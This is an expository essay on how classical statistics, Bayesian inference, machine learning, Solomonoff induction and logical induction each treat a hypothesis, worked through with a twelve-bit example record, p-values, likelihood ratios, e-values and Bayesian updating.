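# What a Hypothesis Is: Constant, Event, Labelling Function and Program in Theories of Inference

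## What kind of thing a hypothesis can be

A theory of inference is a set of rules for using data to reach conclusions that the data alone do not settle, such as which general claim to believe or what to expect next. Every such theory includes hypotheses, the candidates that the data should help people choose between. Statisticians fit models and test claims about populations, computer scientists build machines that find regularities in data, and philosophers since Hume have worried about what could justify any inference from past cases to new ones. *Machine Learning, Statistical Inference and Induction* (1999), a notebook page last updated in March 2026, describes these as very similar questions with different labels. Researchers in all these fields use the word "hypothesis", but for different mathematical objects. In classical statistics it is an unknown number, in Bayesian statistics a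 set, in machine learning often a function, and in Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, a computer program.

A short record of twelve bits, each a 0 or a 1, is enough to bring the differences out:

110110110110

Suppose nobody knows where the bits came from. One person might guess that they record tosses of a coin that favours 1. Another might guess that every third bit is 0, and another that some rule produced the whole sequence.

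"The coin favours 1" is about a quantity, the chance of a 1 on each toss, which statisticians usually write as θ (theta). It means that θ is greater than one half. No record of tosses, however long, can logically contradict it, because a coin biased towards 1 could still land 0 twelve times in a row.

"Every third bit is 0" divides the possible records into those with a 0 at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 and the rest. The other eight bits could be anything. The hypothesis doesn't involve chance, and anyone can check which group the actual record is in.

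No record could count against the hypothesis "some rule produced this", because for any finite string there is a rule that prints it, even if the rule just copies the string out in full. To make the hypothesis testable, one has to name a particular rule, such as "write 110 over and over", and the hypothesis is then a set of instructions.

The three guesses concern a number, a set of records and the existence of a set of instructions. Mathematicians and programmers would say that these differ in type. An object's type is the kind of thing it is, which determines what can be done with it. One can halve a number, take the complement of a set, evaluate a function at an input and run a program, but most of these operations make no sense when applied to the wrong type of object. Asking for the probability of 2/3 makes no sense, because a number does not have a probability. The question "What is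 the probability that θ equals 2/3?" may have an answer, but only within a model that allows "θ equals 2/3" to have a probability. Much of the long disagreement between Bayesian and classical statisticians is about whether to set up such a model, which Bayesians do and classical statisticians decline to do.

### Events, measures, functions and programs

A probability model starts from a sample space, the set of all outcomes the model allows. For two bits it is {00, 01, 10, 11}; for twelve bits it contains 4,096 strings. An event is a subset of the sample space. "The two bits are equal" is the event {00, 11}. The events in a model form an algebra, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) defines as a collection of sets built up by taking complements and unions. For events, "not" means the complement, which contains the outcomes outside an event. "Or"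 means the union of two events, which contains the outcomes in at least one of them, and "and" means their intersection, which contains the outcomes in both.

A probability measure P assigns every event a number between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the whole sample space, and if two events have no outcome in common, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. For two tosses of a fair coin, each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4, so the event "the two bits are equal" has probability 1/2. A biased coin has the same sample space and events but a different measure.

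The conditional probability of an event Q given an event R is the share of R's probability that also belongs to Q:

P(Q | R) = P(Q ∩ R) / P(R), whenever P(R) is above 0.

With two fair tosses, the probability that both bits are 1, given that at least one of them is, is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. The definition of conditional probability requires an event on each side of the bar, so "the probability of the record given the hypothesis" is a conditional probability only for someone who treats hypotheses as events. Classical statisticians write P with the hypothesis h as a subscript, where h labels one measure in a family. Bayesians write P(s | h) for the probability of a sample s because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they accept the hypothesis as an argument of the probability function.

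A function matches each input with exactly one output. A random variable is a function that matches each outcome in the sample space with a value, usually a number. For example, "how many 1s there are" is a random variable on the two-bit sample space, and its value at 01 is 1. Fixing the value of a random variable gives an event, so "there is exactly one 1" is the event {01, 10}. Bayesians make an event out of an unknown number θ in the same way. They enlarge the sample space so that each outcome contains a value of θ as well as a record, which makes "θ equals 2/3" a subset of the sample space and therefore an event.

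A program is a finite text of instructions for a computer. It expresses an algorithm, which *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* describes as a procedure written down so well that machines can be built to follow it. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, "write 110 over and over" and "write 0 at every position divisible by 3 and 1 everywhere else" are two programs, but they produce the same endless sequence and so compute the same function from positions to bits. A program can also run forever without printing anything. Some functions can't be computed by any program, because all programs can be put in a single numbered list, but no such list can contain every function from positions to bits.

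Whether a theory counts programs or functions as hypotheses affects its predictions. Czech Technical University's *Universal Learning*, a set of lecture slides on Solomonoff's theory, gives the intuition that a sequence should have a higher probability if several simple programs generate it. If the hypotheses were functions, those programs would all count as one hypothesis.

### Where the list of types comes from

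The Machine Learning Subwiki's *Solomonoff induction* sets these types side by side in a short list. The page is a set of working notes, with its author's doubts left in, and so carries less authority than a textbook. But the question it poses, what the type of a hypothesis is, is one that textbooks seldom need to raise, since each of them stays within one theory. Its answers, with examples from the twelve-bit record, are these:

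- In classical statistics a hypothesis is a constant that happens to be unknown, such as a θ of 2/3.
- In Bayesian statistics it is an event, such as the set of all outcomes in which θ is 2/3.
- In supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine learns from examples with known answers, it is a function from objects to labels. The objects might be positions in the record and the labels the bits found there.
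- In Solomonoff induction it is a program, such as "write 110 over and over".
- In logical induction, a theory of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, it may be a trader, a program that buys and sells shares in those statements.

The first entry is a kind of shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a statistical hypothesis as a general statement that a probability distribution over the sample space can express, which makes it a claim about the coin and not a number. A value of θ can name such a statement as long as different values give different distributions, but "the coin favours 1" requires a range of values.

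The list has a question mark after "program" and an "I guess" before the entry on traders, and both hesitations are reasonable. Solomonoff induction comes in several versions. In one, a hypothesis is a program that prints bits, and a single wrong bit refutes it. In another, a hypothesis is a program that assigns probabilities to bits, for instance "give 1 a probability of 2/3 at every step", and a surprising bit counts against it without refuting it. The versions may eventually make much the same predictions, but their hypotheses are different objects.

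It is less clear what to call a hypothesis in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), where either a sentence or a trader could qualify. The paper deals with uncertainty that no observation of the world can remove, such as whether a certain far-off digit of π is a 7. It treats each mathematical sentence as a stock whose shares are worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and interprets the price of a share as the sentence's probability. The prices count as good if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A sentence resembles a Bayesian hypothesis because it has a probability. A trader is a way of exploiting some pattern in the data, though it has no probability. The Machine Learning Subwiki favours the trader as the hypothesis because it can concentrate on a single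 pattern, whereas hypotheses in the other frameworks cannot.

However, a trader's strategy may involve no view of the facts. For example, a trader that buys "A or B" and sells A whenever "A or B" is cheaper can profit from the inconsistency without estimating how likely A is, so it is hard to justify calling that trader a hypothesis about A.

### Whether the types differ in more than notation

A reader may suspect that the list only shows different ways of writing down the same thing, since the theories were built for different jobs. The Machine Learning Subwiki distinguishes model selection (which law is behind the data?), sequence prediction (what comes next?) and supervised learning (what label goes with this new object?). Its author suggests, while admitting to being unsure of the details, that a good method for sequence prediction would more or less handle the other two jobs, because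 they can be recast as sequence prediction.

Such translations exist, but they tend to need something the original hypothesis lacked. Treating "θ equals 2/3" as an event with a probability requires a prior, which is the probability assigned to it before any data. A function that labels each position 0 or 1 can give probabilities for the next bit only with an added estimate of how often the function errs.

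Some people refuse on principle to assign a probability to a hypothesis. If probability is physical, a frequency or a tendency in things that happen repeatedly, then a hypothesis cannot have one. It is true or false "once and for all", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and there is no series of similar cases in which it is true two times in three. A Bayesian who gives it a probability must therefore mean something else by the word, usually a degree of belief. This disagreement is about what probability is, so changing the notation will not resolve it.

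### Four questions to put to any hypothesis

The types come apart most clearly when one puts the same questions to each of them.

1. What follows from it about the data? A θ of exactly 2/3 fixes a probability for every possible record. "Every third bit is 0" settles four of the twelve bits and has no consequences for the rest, which makes it a partial hypothesis.

2. What would make it true? Reading the twelve bits is enough to settle whether every third one of them is 0. No finite record settles whether θ is 2/3, and a bet on it would never pay out, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for anyone who explains degrees of belief as a willingness to bet. For some types "true" is hardly the right word. People may be content with a labelling function that gets a few labels wrong, and a trader makes a profit or a loss.

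3. Do "and", "or" and "not" turn hypotheses into hypotheses? With events they always do. With numbers they do not, since no number is "1/2 or 2/3"; one has to move up to sets of numbers. Labelling functions hold a trap. If the labels are 0 and 1, reversing every label gives another labelling function, but that function is wrong everywhere the first was right, which is a far stronger claim than that the first was wrong somewhere.

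4. What does a new observation do to it? It may eliminate the hypothesis or only change its weight. The encyclopedia's example, which it takes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and who gets five cups out of five right. A classical test rejects the hypothesis that she is guessing, because a guesser would manage this only about 3% of the time. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of 1/3 that she has some real ability (a 3/4 chance of being right about each cup) and 2/3 that she is guessing ends up at roughly 4/5 for the ability. The guessing hypothesis keeps the remaining fifth.

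### The thirteenth bit

Now suppose that one more bit arrives after the twelve, and that it is a 0.

Most people would have bet on a 1, since the next repeat of the pattern 110 would have begun with one. The Czech Technical University slides have a simpler example, in which another 1 is more probable than a 0 after eight 1s in a row because a shorter program can print the unbroken run. A surprise is useful for comparing theories, since nearly any method looks sensible while the pattern holds, and a record of thirteen bits is short enough to work through by hand.

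The 0 in thirteenth place disproves the guess that the record is "Write 110 over and over". It doesn't affect "Every third bit is 0", because 13 is not a multiple of 3. "The coin favours 1" loses a little support but is still quite believable with eight 1s in thirteen tosses. Anyone who had allowed only rules that print a 1 in thirteenth place has no true hypothesis left and needs some way to decide what to do next.

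The hypothesis "some rule produced this" is as consistent with the bits as it was before the pattern broke. Its defender can now offer "write 110 four times, then write 0", a rule that nobody had proposed earlier. This rule fits all thirteen bits, but the theories disagree about how much credit it should get for fitting bits that its inventor had already seen.

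## An unknown constant, in classical statistics

Before classical statisticians can draw any conclusion from the record 110110110110, they have to choose a family of probability measures that might have produced it. The usual family for coin tosses assumes that every toss lands 1 with the same chance θ, whatever the other tosses did. A record with n ones among t tosses then has the probability

P_θ(record) = θ^n × (1 − θ)^(t − n).

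Each value of θ between 0 and 1 gives a probability measure on the 4,096 possible records. A quantity that picks one measure out of a family is called a parameter. If θ is 1/2, every record has probability 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. If θ is 2/3, the twelve-bit record has probability 256/531,441, or about 0.00048, while a record of twelve 0s has a probability of about two in a million.

The coin has one θ, which is unknown and doesn't change when the coin is tossed. In this sense, classical statistics is about an unknown constant. A textbook chapter by Mukhopadhyay accordingly defines a hypothesis as a statement about an unknown parameter.

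### From constants to sets of measures

A single number can represent the hypothesis "θ equals 2/3", but not "the coin favours 1". Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called the first kind of hypothesis simple and the second composite. A simple hypothesis specifies the probability law completely, while a composite one gives the form of the law but leaves one or more parameters open.

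Their example is the normal distribution, the bell curve, which has two parameters, its centre and its spread. The hypothesis that the centre is 0 and the spread is 1 is simple, while the hypothesis that the centre is 0, with the spread left open, is composite. They treat a composite hypothesis as a subset of all the simple hypotheses admissible in the problem, so even in 1933 "a hypothesis is a constant" was true only of simple hypotheses.

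Statisticians now usually apply the set definition to both cases. *The E-measure* (Koning, 2026) states the modern form of this convention, in which a model is a collection of probability measures and a hypothesis is any subset of the model. A hypothesis is true if it contains the measure that produced the data. It implies any other hypothesis that contains it, so "θ equals 2/3" implies "the coin favours 1". A simple hypothesis is a set with one member.

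A classical hypothesis and a Bayesian event are both sets, but the hypothesis is a set of probability measures and the event is a set of outcomes. The measure for θ = 2/3 gives a probability to every set of records, such as "the first bit is 1", but not to {θ = 2/3}, because that is not a set of records.

### Why a constant has no probability

Neyman (1937) gives the full argument in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*. His definition of a random variable excludes any function that has the same value for every outcome, as a constant does. The event "the constant lies between a and b" therefore contains either every outcome or none, so its probability is 1 or 0.

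One of his examples is the thousandth decimal of π. He didn't know what it was, but he denied that this made it random, because its value doesn't depend on the result of any random experiment. Another is the average income of the people who lived in London in 1935. The probability that it was between £100 and £300 is either 1 or 0, and one would have to find out the income to know which. By then the probability would be useless, since an inequality states the same fact more simply.

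A digit drawn at random from the expansion of π, however, is a random variable. For Neyman, this depends on whether a random procedure produced the number, not on whether anyone knows it. Likewise, if someone draws a coin at random from a bag of differently biased coins, θ is a random variable, and Neyman would use Bayes' theorem to turn prior probabilities into posterior ones. He thinks that such cases are rare, and that even then people seldom know the prior.

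Neyman acknowledges that his argument depends on his definition of probability. He compares rival theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, which contradict each other but are equally legitimate. Harold Jeffreys, who communicated the paper to the Royal Society, had a theory that does give fractional probabilities to quantities like the London income. Neyman has shown that a statement about a fixed θ has probability 0 or 1 within the classical model, but not that everyone must use that model. A Bayesian can accept every step of his reasoning and still enlarge the sample space so that θ varies across it.

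Fisher (1922) thought that loose language encouraged people to overlook the distinction between the true value they wanted to know and the estimate they calculated from data. Statisticians used the same word, such as "mean", for both. The estimate varies from sample to sample and so has a probability distribution. When writers spoke of a "probable error", they sometimes implied that the true value was also subject to error. Fisher blamed this confusion for the survival of inverse probability, the older name for reasoning from data to the probability of their causes.

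### Testing a constant

Since data can't change the probability of a classical hypothesis, statisticians use the data to decide whether to reject it. The simplest tool is the p-value, which is the probability, calculated as if the hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one that occurred. Suppose that the hypothesis is θ = 1/2, that "extreme" means "many 1s", and that the twelve-bit record has eight 1s. Of the 4,096 possible records, 495 have exactly eight 1s, 220 have nine, 66 have ten, 12 have eleven and one has twelve. These add up to 794, so the p-value is 794/4,096, or about 0.194. Few statisticians would reject the hypothesis on this result, because the customary threshold is 0.05.

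Somebody has to decide what counts as extreme, because the hypothesis doesn't determine it. A fair coin gives every record the same probability, so the improbability of one particular record can't be a reason to reject the hypothesis. In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, Shen (2009) illustrates the puzzle with a factory that sells shuffled packs of cards. Its inspectors are supposed to hold back badly shuffled packs, yet perfect shuffling makes all orders equally probable. Shen answers that an improbable event discredits a hypothesis only if it is also simple to describe or someone specified it in advance.

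Neyman and Pearson instead considered the alternatives to the hypothesis. A test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. They compare these errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one, and leave the investigator to decide which is worse. They then show mathematically how to make one error as rare as possible while keeping the rate of the other below a chosen limit.

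For two simple hypotheses the solution uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one hypothesis gives to the actual data divided by the probability that the other gives to them. For θ = 2/3 against θ = 1/2 the twelve-bit record gives

(256/531,441) / (1/4,096) = 1.97.

The record is about twice as probable when θ is 2/3 as when the coin is fair. Each 1 multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by 4/3, and each 0 multiplies it by 2/3.

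Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test rejects the fair-coin hypothesis for the records with the highest likelihood ratios. If the records that lead to rejection can have a total probability of at most 5% under the fair coin, each record added to the set uses up some of that 5% and raises the chance of detecting a biased coin. Starting with the highest ratio and working down gives the greatest chance of detection within the limit. Swapping any of these records for ones outside the set with the same total probability under the fair coin cannot raise that chance. This result is often called the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

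With twelve tosses, the best test of θ = 1/2 against θ = 2/3 rejects the fair coin after ten or more 1s. It wrongly rejects a fair coin 1.9% of the time. Rejecting after nine 1s as well would raise that rate to 7.3%, over the limit. But when θ = 2/3, the test rejects the fair coin only 18% of the time, because twelve tosses are too few to tell the two coins apart. Failing to reject after eight 1s is therefore hardly evidence that the coin is fair, since the test would usually fail to reject with the biased coin too.

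Rejecting after ten or more 1s is also the best rule against θ = 0.6, θ = 0.9 or any other value above 1/2. Neyman and Pearson point out that in such a case even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test. If values below 1/2 are also possible, no single test is best against every alternative, because the best test against a coin that favours 0 rejects after too few 1s.

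The p-value also depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. The twelve-bit record ends with its fourth 0, so the plan could have been to toss until the fourth 0 appeared. "At least as extreme" would then mean at least eight 1s before the fourth 0, which has a probability of 232/2,048 under the fair coin. The p-value for the same twelve bits would be 0.113 instead of 0.194, while the likelihood ratio would still be 1.97. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people find this unacceptable because an experimenter's intentions are not part of the evidence. Others reply that a theory that ignores stopping plans can't guard against people who keep collecting data until they like the result.

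### Estimating a constant

A statistician may want a range of plausible values for θ rather than a test of one value. The best-fitting value, called the maximum likelihood estimate, is the one that makes the data most probable. For coin tosses it is the proportion of 1s, here 8/12. This estimate can be a poor guide to belief. For the lady who gets all five cups of tea right, it is 1, but hardly anyone would conclude that she never makes mistakes.

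Neyman's confidence interval is a pair of limits calculated from the data by a rule with a special property. Whatever the true θ is, the rule must produce limits that enclose it with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99%. One way to get such a rule is to test every possible θ and keep the values that the data do not reject. If each test allows an error of 2.5% on either side, the twelve-bit record gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.90. It contains 1/2 and 2/3 and much else. (Because the number of 1s is a whole number, the rule encloses the true value slightly more than 95% of the time.)

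Once the tosses have given limits of 0.35 and 0.90, the statement that θ lies between them is either true or false. Nothing in it is random, because θ never was and the limits are now known. Many people nevertheless read the interval as a 95% probability that θ is between 0.35 and 0.90. Neyman considers a case like this, with calculated limits of 1 and 2, and asks whether the true value has the stated probability of lying between them. He writes that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

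An absurd rule shows the difference. Suppose we ignore the coin and draw at random from twenty tickets, one of which is marked. If the ticket is unmarked, we announce that θ is between 0 and 1, and if it is marked, we announce that θ is between 2 and 3. The announcements will be right 95% of the time, yet nobody would give either one a 95% probability. Sensible rules don't fail so badly, but their guarantee also covers the rule, not the particular interval.

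Neyman thinks this is enough for practical purposes. A statistician who always uses 99% intervals will be right in about 99% of cases, even if each case is a different problem about a different constant.

The thirteenth bit, the unexpected 0, makes the case against the fair coin weaker on each measure:

| | Twelve bits | Thirteen bits |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value for θ = 1/2 | 0.194 | 0.291 |
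| Likelihood ratio, 2/3 against 1/2 | 1.97 | 1.32 |
| Best-fitting θ | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.32 to 0.86 |

These changes are small. The last bit would have surprised someone who had noticed the repeating 110, but the table doesn't reflect that surprise.

### Why the order of the bits makes no difference

P_θ depends on the record only through the number of 1s and the number of tosses. Statisticians call the number of 1s a sufficient statistic here because it contains all the information in the data about θ. All 495 records with eight 1s, including 111111110000, therefore give the same p-value of 0.194, likelihood ratio of 1.97 and interval.

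The restriction comes from the choice of family, not from classical statistics itself. A statistician could allow two parameters, one for the positions divisible by 3 and one for the rest. The member of this family that always gives 0 at every third position and 1 elsewhere assigns the twelve-bit record a probability of 1, so its likelihood ratio against the fair coin is 4,096. The thirteenth bit reduces that ratio to zero, because it is a 0 where this member allows only a 1. A neighbouring member that differs only in giving a 1 at the ordinary positions with probability 8/9 still has a likelihood ratio of about 355 against the fair coin on all thirteen bits. The larger family would give quite different figures for 111111110000.

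So the available constants determine which patterns can count as evidence. The figure of 355 would be hard to interpret unless the statistician had a reason, before seeing the record, to treat every third position separately.

### E-values and the E-measure

A traditional test either rejects a hypothesis or does not. Over the past few years statisticians have developed a graded measure of evidence, the e-value. An e-value against a hypothesis is a nonnegative number, calculated from the data, with an average of at most 1 under every probability measure in the hypothesis. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis.

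The likelihood ratio of 1.97 is an e-value against θ = 1/2. Its average under the fair coin is the sum, over all possible records, of each record's ratio times its fair-coin probability. The fair-coin probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the records' probabilities under θ = 2/3, which is 1. If the coin is fair, an e-value of 20 or more therefore has a probability of at most 1/20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. A rejection threshold of 20 thus keeps the rate of false rejections to at most 5%, and 1.97 is well below that threshold.

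A statistician can multiply the e-values from successive batches of data, like winnings from a series of bets, and stop at any time. The thirteenth bit multiplies the product by 2/3, reducing it from 1.97 to 1.32.

Koning extends the idea from one hypothesis to a class of hypotheses. His E-measure assigns evidence to every hypothesis in the class, subject to one axiom, that the evidence against "A or B" is the smaller of the evidence against A and the evidence against B, because refuting "A or B" requires refuting both. The probability of "A or B", by contrast, is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B exclude each other.

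For example, if θ = 2/3 is chosen before the tosses as a fixed standard of comparison, the evidence against any other θ is the probability of the record under 2/3 divided by its probability under that θ. This gives 16 against θ = 1/3 and 1.97 against θ = 1/2. The evidence against the composite hypotheses "θ is 1/3 or 1/2" and "θ is at most 1/2" is also 1.97, since 1/2 is the member of each that fits best.

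Koning justifies the axiom by starting from two weaker requirements: an impossible hypothesis has infinite evidence against it, and a hypothesis never has less evidence against it than anything it implies. Someone could meet both by claiming evidence of 4 against A, 2 against B and 1 against "A or B". But they could raise the 1 to 2 without breaking the guarantee about averages, so claiming only 1 wastes evidence. Koning proves that, under some technical conditions, every valid assignment that meets the two requirements either is an E-measure or can be improved into one. The main condition is that the "and" of any hypotheses in the class is also in the class.

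E-measures also allow a kind of updating that needs no probabilities for hypotheses. The E-prior measures the existing evidence against each hypothesis, and multiplying it by the new evidence gives the E-posterior. If the first twelve bits supply the E-prior, its values are 16 against θ = 1/3 and 1.97 against θ = 1/2. The thirteenth bit multiplies these by 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, giving E-posterior values of 8 and 1.32.

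For the hypothesis "θ is 1/3 or 1/2", multiplying its own prior evidence, 1.97, by the new evidence against it, 1/2, gives 0.99. This breaks the axiom because it is below both 8 and 1.32. Koning instead multiplies for the smallest hypotheses first and then takes the minimum, which gives 1.32 but a somewhat weaker guarantee about the average. Either way, the guarantee is relative to the E-prior, so a person who starts with evidence of 10 against a hypothesis, based on nothing, may end up with a large and equally baseless E-posterior.

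Near the end of the paper, Koning drops the convention that a hypothesis is a set of probability measures. The only part of his theory that has to change is the definition of valid evidence. In his main example, the hypotheses are sets of outcomes, such as "the next bit is 0", and the evidence against whatever actually happens must average at most 1.

Suppose the model allows only θ = 1/2 and θ = 2/3. A forecaster may then claim evidence of 2 against "the next bit is 0" and none against "the next bit is 1". The average evidence against the actual outcome is 1 for the fair coin and 2/3 for the biased one, so the claim is valid. It is wrong about the thirteenth bit, but a valid claim can be wrong. In this version a hypothesis has the same type as a Bayesian event but no assigned prior probability.

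### The probability that people want

Most people who test a hypothesis would like to know how probable it is. In *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity*, Gao, Li and Vitányi object that Neyman-Pearson tests cannot provide this probability, or even establish the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. The first objection is correct. The second goes too far, at least for two simple hypotheses, because the likelihood ratio used in the test compares how well they fit the data.

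A bag holds 1,000 coins, of which ten have a θ of 2/3 and the rest are fair. Someone tosses each coin twelve times and rejects the hypothesis that it is fair if ten or more tosses give 1. About 19 fair coins and about two biased ones will fail the test, so only about one rejected coin in eleven is biased. If half the coins in the bag were biased, about nine rejected coins in ten would be biased, even though the test and its error rates are the same. The base-rate fallacy is to treat a rejection as settling whether a coin is biased, without considering the proportion of biased coins in the bag.

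Classical statisticians can reply that the contents of the bag are a physical fact. Anyone who knows them should use them, because a θ drawn from a bag is a random variable and has a probability in the classical sense. If there is no bag, there is no proportion to know. Neyman objects to assuming a distribution for convenience in that case, such as treating all values of θ as equally probable beforehand. The resulting figure looks like a probability, but there is no reason to expect it to match any actual frequency.

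From the start, Neyman and Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could, by itself, provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. Instead, they offered "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

This is a good answer for a factory that inspects thousands of batches and has to accept or scrap each one. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know about a single coin, and scientists are often in that position. Fisher and others since have tried to interpret classical results as evidence, and e-values can be used that way too. An e-value of 1.97 is a little evidence against a fair coin, and 1.32 is less. But neither number is a probability, so a person who has to offer odds on whether this coin is fair can't get them from an e-value alone. They would also have to say how probable the bias was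 before the first toss.

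## An event, in Bayesian inference

Someone who wants to offer odds on whether the coin is fair needs a model in which "θ equals 1/2" is a set of outcomes. Bayesian statisticians therefore define each outcome as a value of θ paired with a record.

### The joint space

Suppose that θ can only be 1/2 or 2/3. Pairing each value with each of the 4,096 records gives a new sample space, the joint space, which contains 8,192 pairs. "θ equals 2/3" is the set of the 4,096 pairs whose first member is 2/3. θ is now a random variable, the function that maps each pair to its first member. Neyman's argument that a constant has no probability doesn't apply to this function, because its value varies between outcomes.

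The data also become an event. "The record is 110110110110" contains two pairs, one for each value of θ.

The probability of a pair is the prior probability of its θ multiplied by the probability of its record under that θ. If each value of θ has a prior of 1/2, the pair (1/2, twelve-bit record) has probability 0.000122, and the pair (2/3, twelve-bit record) has probability 0.000241. The conditional probability of the record given "θ equals 2/3" is 0.000241 divided by the prior of 1/2, or 0.000482, which is also the value a classical statistician calculates from P_θ. The Bayesian model therefore keeps the whole classical family and adds only the prior.

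With a hypothesis h and a sample s both being events, the definition of conditional probability gives the probability of "h and s" in two ways:

P(h ∩ s) = P(h | s) × P(s) = P(s | h) × P(h).

Dividing by P(s) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s).

P(s) needs no separate assumption, because it is the sum, over all the hypotheses in the model, of each one's prior multiplied by its likelihood. Nobody disputes the theorem, which takes two lines to prove, but classical statisticians object to applying it to a hypothesis h.

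### Conditionalization

Conditionalization is the rule that a person who learns s, and nothing more, should replace P(h) with P(h | s). In the joint space, this means crossing out every pair whose record is not s. The twelve bits eliminate all but two of the 8,192 pairs, and those two have probabilities of 0.000122 and 0.000241. Dividing each by their total, so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior probabilities, 0.336 for the fair coin and 0.664 for θ = 2/3.

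These posteriors can serve as the priors for the next toss. The thirteenth bit is a 0, which has a probability of 1/2 under the fair coin and 1/3 under the other hypothesis, so the posteriors become 0.432 and 0.568.

The data affect this calculation only through the likelihood ratio of 1.97. If the coin came from a bag in which 10 of 1,000 coins have a θ of 2/3, the same record would raise the probability that θ is 2/3 from 0.01 to just under 0.02. The prior matters less with more data. After 120 tosses with eighty 1s, a prior of 0.5 would rise to 0.999 and a prior of 0.01 would rise to 0.90.

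The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates Bayes' theorem, which relates several probabilities held at one time, from the updating rule, which relates beliefs at different times. Someone could accept the theorem and still break the rule. The usual argument against breaking it is a dynamic Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees the person a loss.

Suppose a woman's conditional probability for θ = 2/3 given the twelve-bit record is 0.664, but she plans to give it a probability of only 0.5 if she sees that record. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her, for 66 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if θ is 2/3, with a refund if any other record turns up. If the record turns up, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents, and she has lost 16 cents whatever θ is. By adding a small side bet that the record will appear, at odds she considers fair, he can ensure that she loses money whether or not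 it appears.

The argument assumes that people should bet at the odds their beliefs imply. Some philosophers instead defend conditionalization by arguing that it makes beliefs more accurate.

### What "and", "or" and "not" do to a hypothesis

Combining events with "and", "or" and "not" gives another event, so a Bayesian who has a probability for each pair has one for every such combination. An event can combine claims about the coin with claims about the data. For example, "θ equals 2/3 and every third bit is 0" is a set of pairs, and its probability before the tosses is 1/2 × 1/81, or about 0.006.

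If two hypotheses exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. The likelihood of this composite hypothesis is instead the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their priors.

Suppose θ may also be 1/3, and consider the composite hypothesis "the coin is biased", meaning that θ is 1/3 or 2/3. If the two values have equal priors, the twelve-bit record is 1.05 times as probable under this hypothesis as under a fair coin. If 2/3 has four times the prior of 1/3, the ratio is 1.60. So we can't say how well the composite hypothesis fits the data without specifying how probable each bias is. In Koning's theory, the evidence against a composite hypothesis depends only on its best-fitting member, so no such weighting is needed.

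The same averaging works for a continuous range of values. The prior is then a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval, and integrals replace the sums. With a flat density over all values from 0 to 1, the probability that the coin favours 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.867 after the twelve bits and falls to 0.788 after the thirteenth. A 95% credal interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.39 to 0.86 after twelve bits. Neyman's confidence interval for the same record is similar, from 0.35 to 0.90. But a person who holds the flat prior should be 95% sure that θ is between 0.39 and 0.86, whereas people are wrong to interpret a confidence interval this way.

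The meaning of "θ is not 2/3" depends on which hypotheses the model includes. If θ can only be 1/2 or 2/3, it means that the coin is fair. Adding a third hypothesis changes that meaning, and can turn evidence for 2/3 into evidence against it.

### A pattern gains belief and loses it

The hypothesis "110 repeats for ever" fixes a probability for every record, so it can also be the first member of a pair, even though it is not a value of θ. Suppose its prior is 0.01, which leaves 0.495 for each of the two coins.

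| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the twelve bits | Posterior after twelve bits | Posterior after the thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1/2 | 0.495 | 0.000244 | 0.012 | 0.432 |
| θ = 2/3 | 0.495 | 0.000482 | 0.023 | 0.568 |
| 110 repeats for ever | 0.01 | 1 | 0.965 | 0 |

The pattern starts with a hundredth of the probability and ends with nearly all of it, because it makes the twelve bits certain, while each coin gives them less than one chance in two thousand. In the smaller model, the bits raised the probability of 2/3 from 0.5 to 0.664. In the larger model, they lowered it from 0.495 to 0.023, although the likelihood of 2/3 is the same in both.

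At this point the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.986. The next bit is 0, which had a probability of only 0.014. The hypothesis "110 repeats for ever" assigned that bit probability 0, so its posterior is now exactly 0. Its probability passes to the two coin hypotheses, whose posteriors are in the ratio 1.32 to 1, as they would be if the pattern had never been considered.

The hypothesis is now false as a matter of logic, despite its twelve correct predictions. A more cautious version would not have been ruled out. Suppose the pattern hypothesis had been that each bit follows the pattern with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that its prior was also 0.01. Its posterior would have been 0.961 after twelve bits, and still 0.388 after the unexpected 0. The cautious version has a slightly lower posterior while the pattern holds, but one exception does not reduce it to zero.

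### Why 0 and 1 are permanent

In Bayes' theorem, the numerator is the prior times the likelihood, so if a hypothesis has a prior of 0, its posterior is 0 for any evidence with nonzero probability. If its prior is 1, its posterior is also 1, because every incompatible hypothesis has a prior of 0 and therefore a posterior of 0.

Suppose one person gives "110 repeats for ever" a prior of one in a million and another gives it 0. After twelve bits the first person's probability for the pattern is 0.003, and after twenty-four bits of unbroken pattern it is 0.87. The second person's probability is still 0, and would still be 0 after a billion bits.

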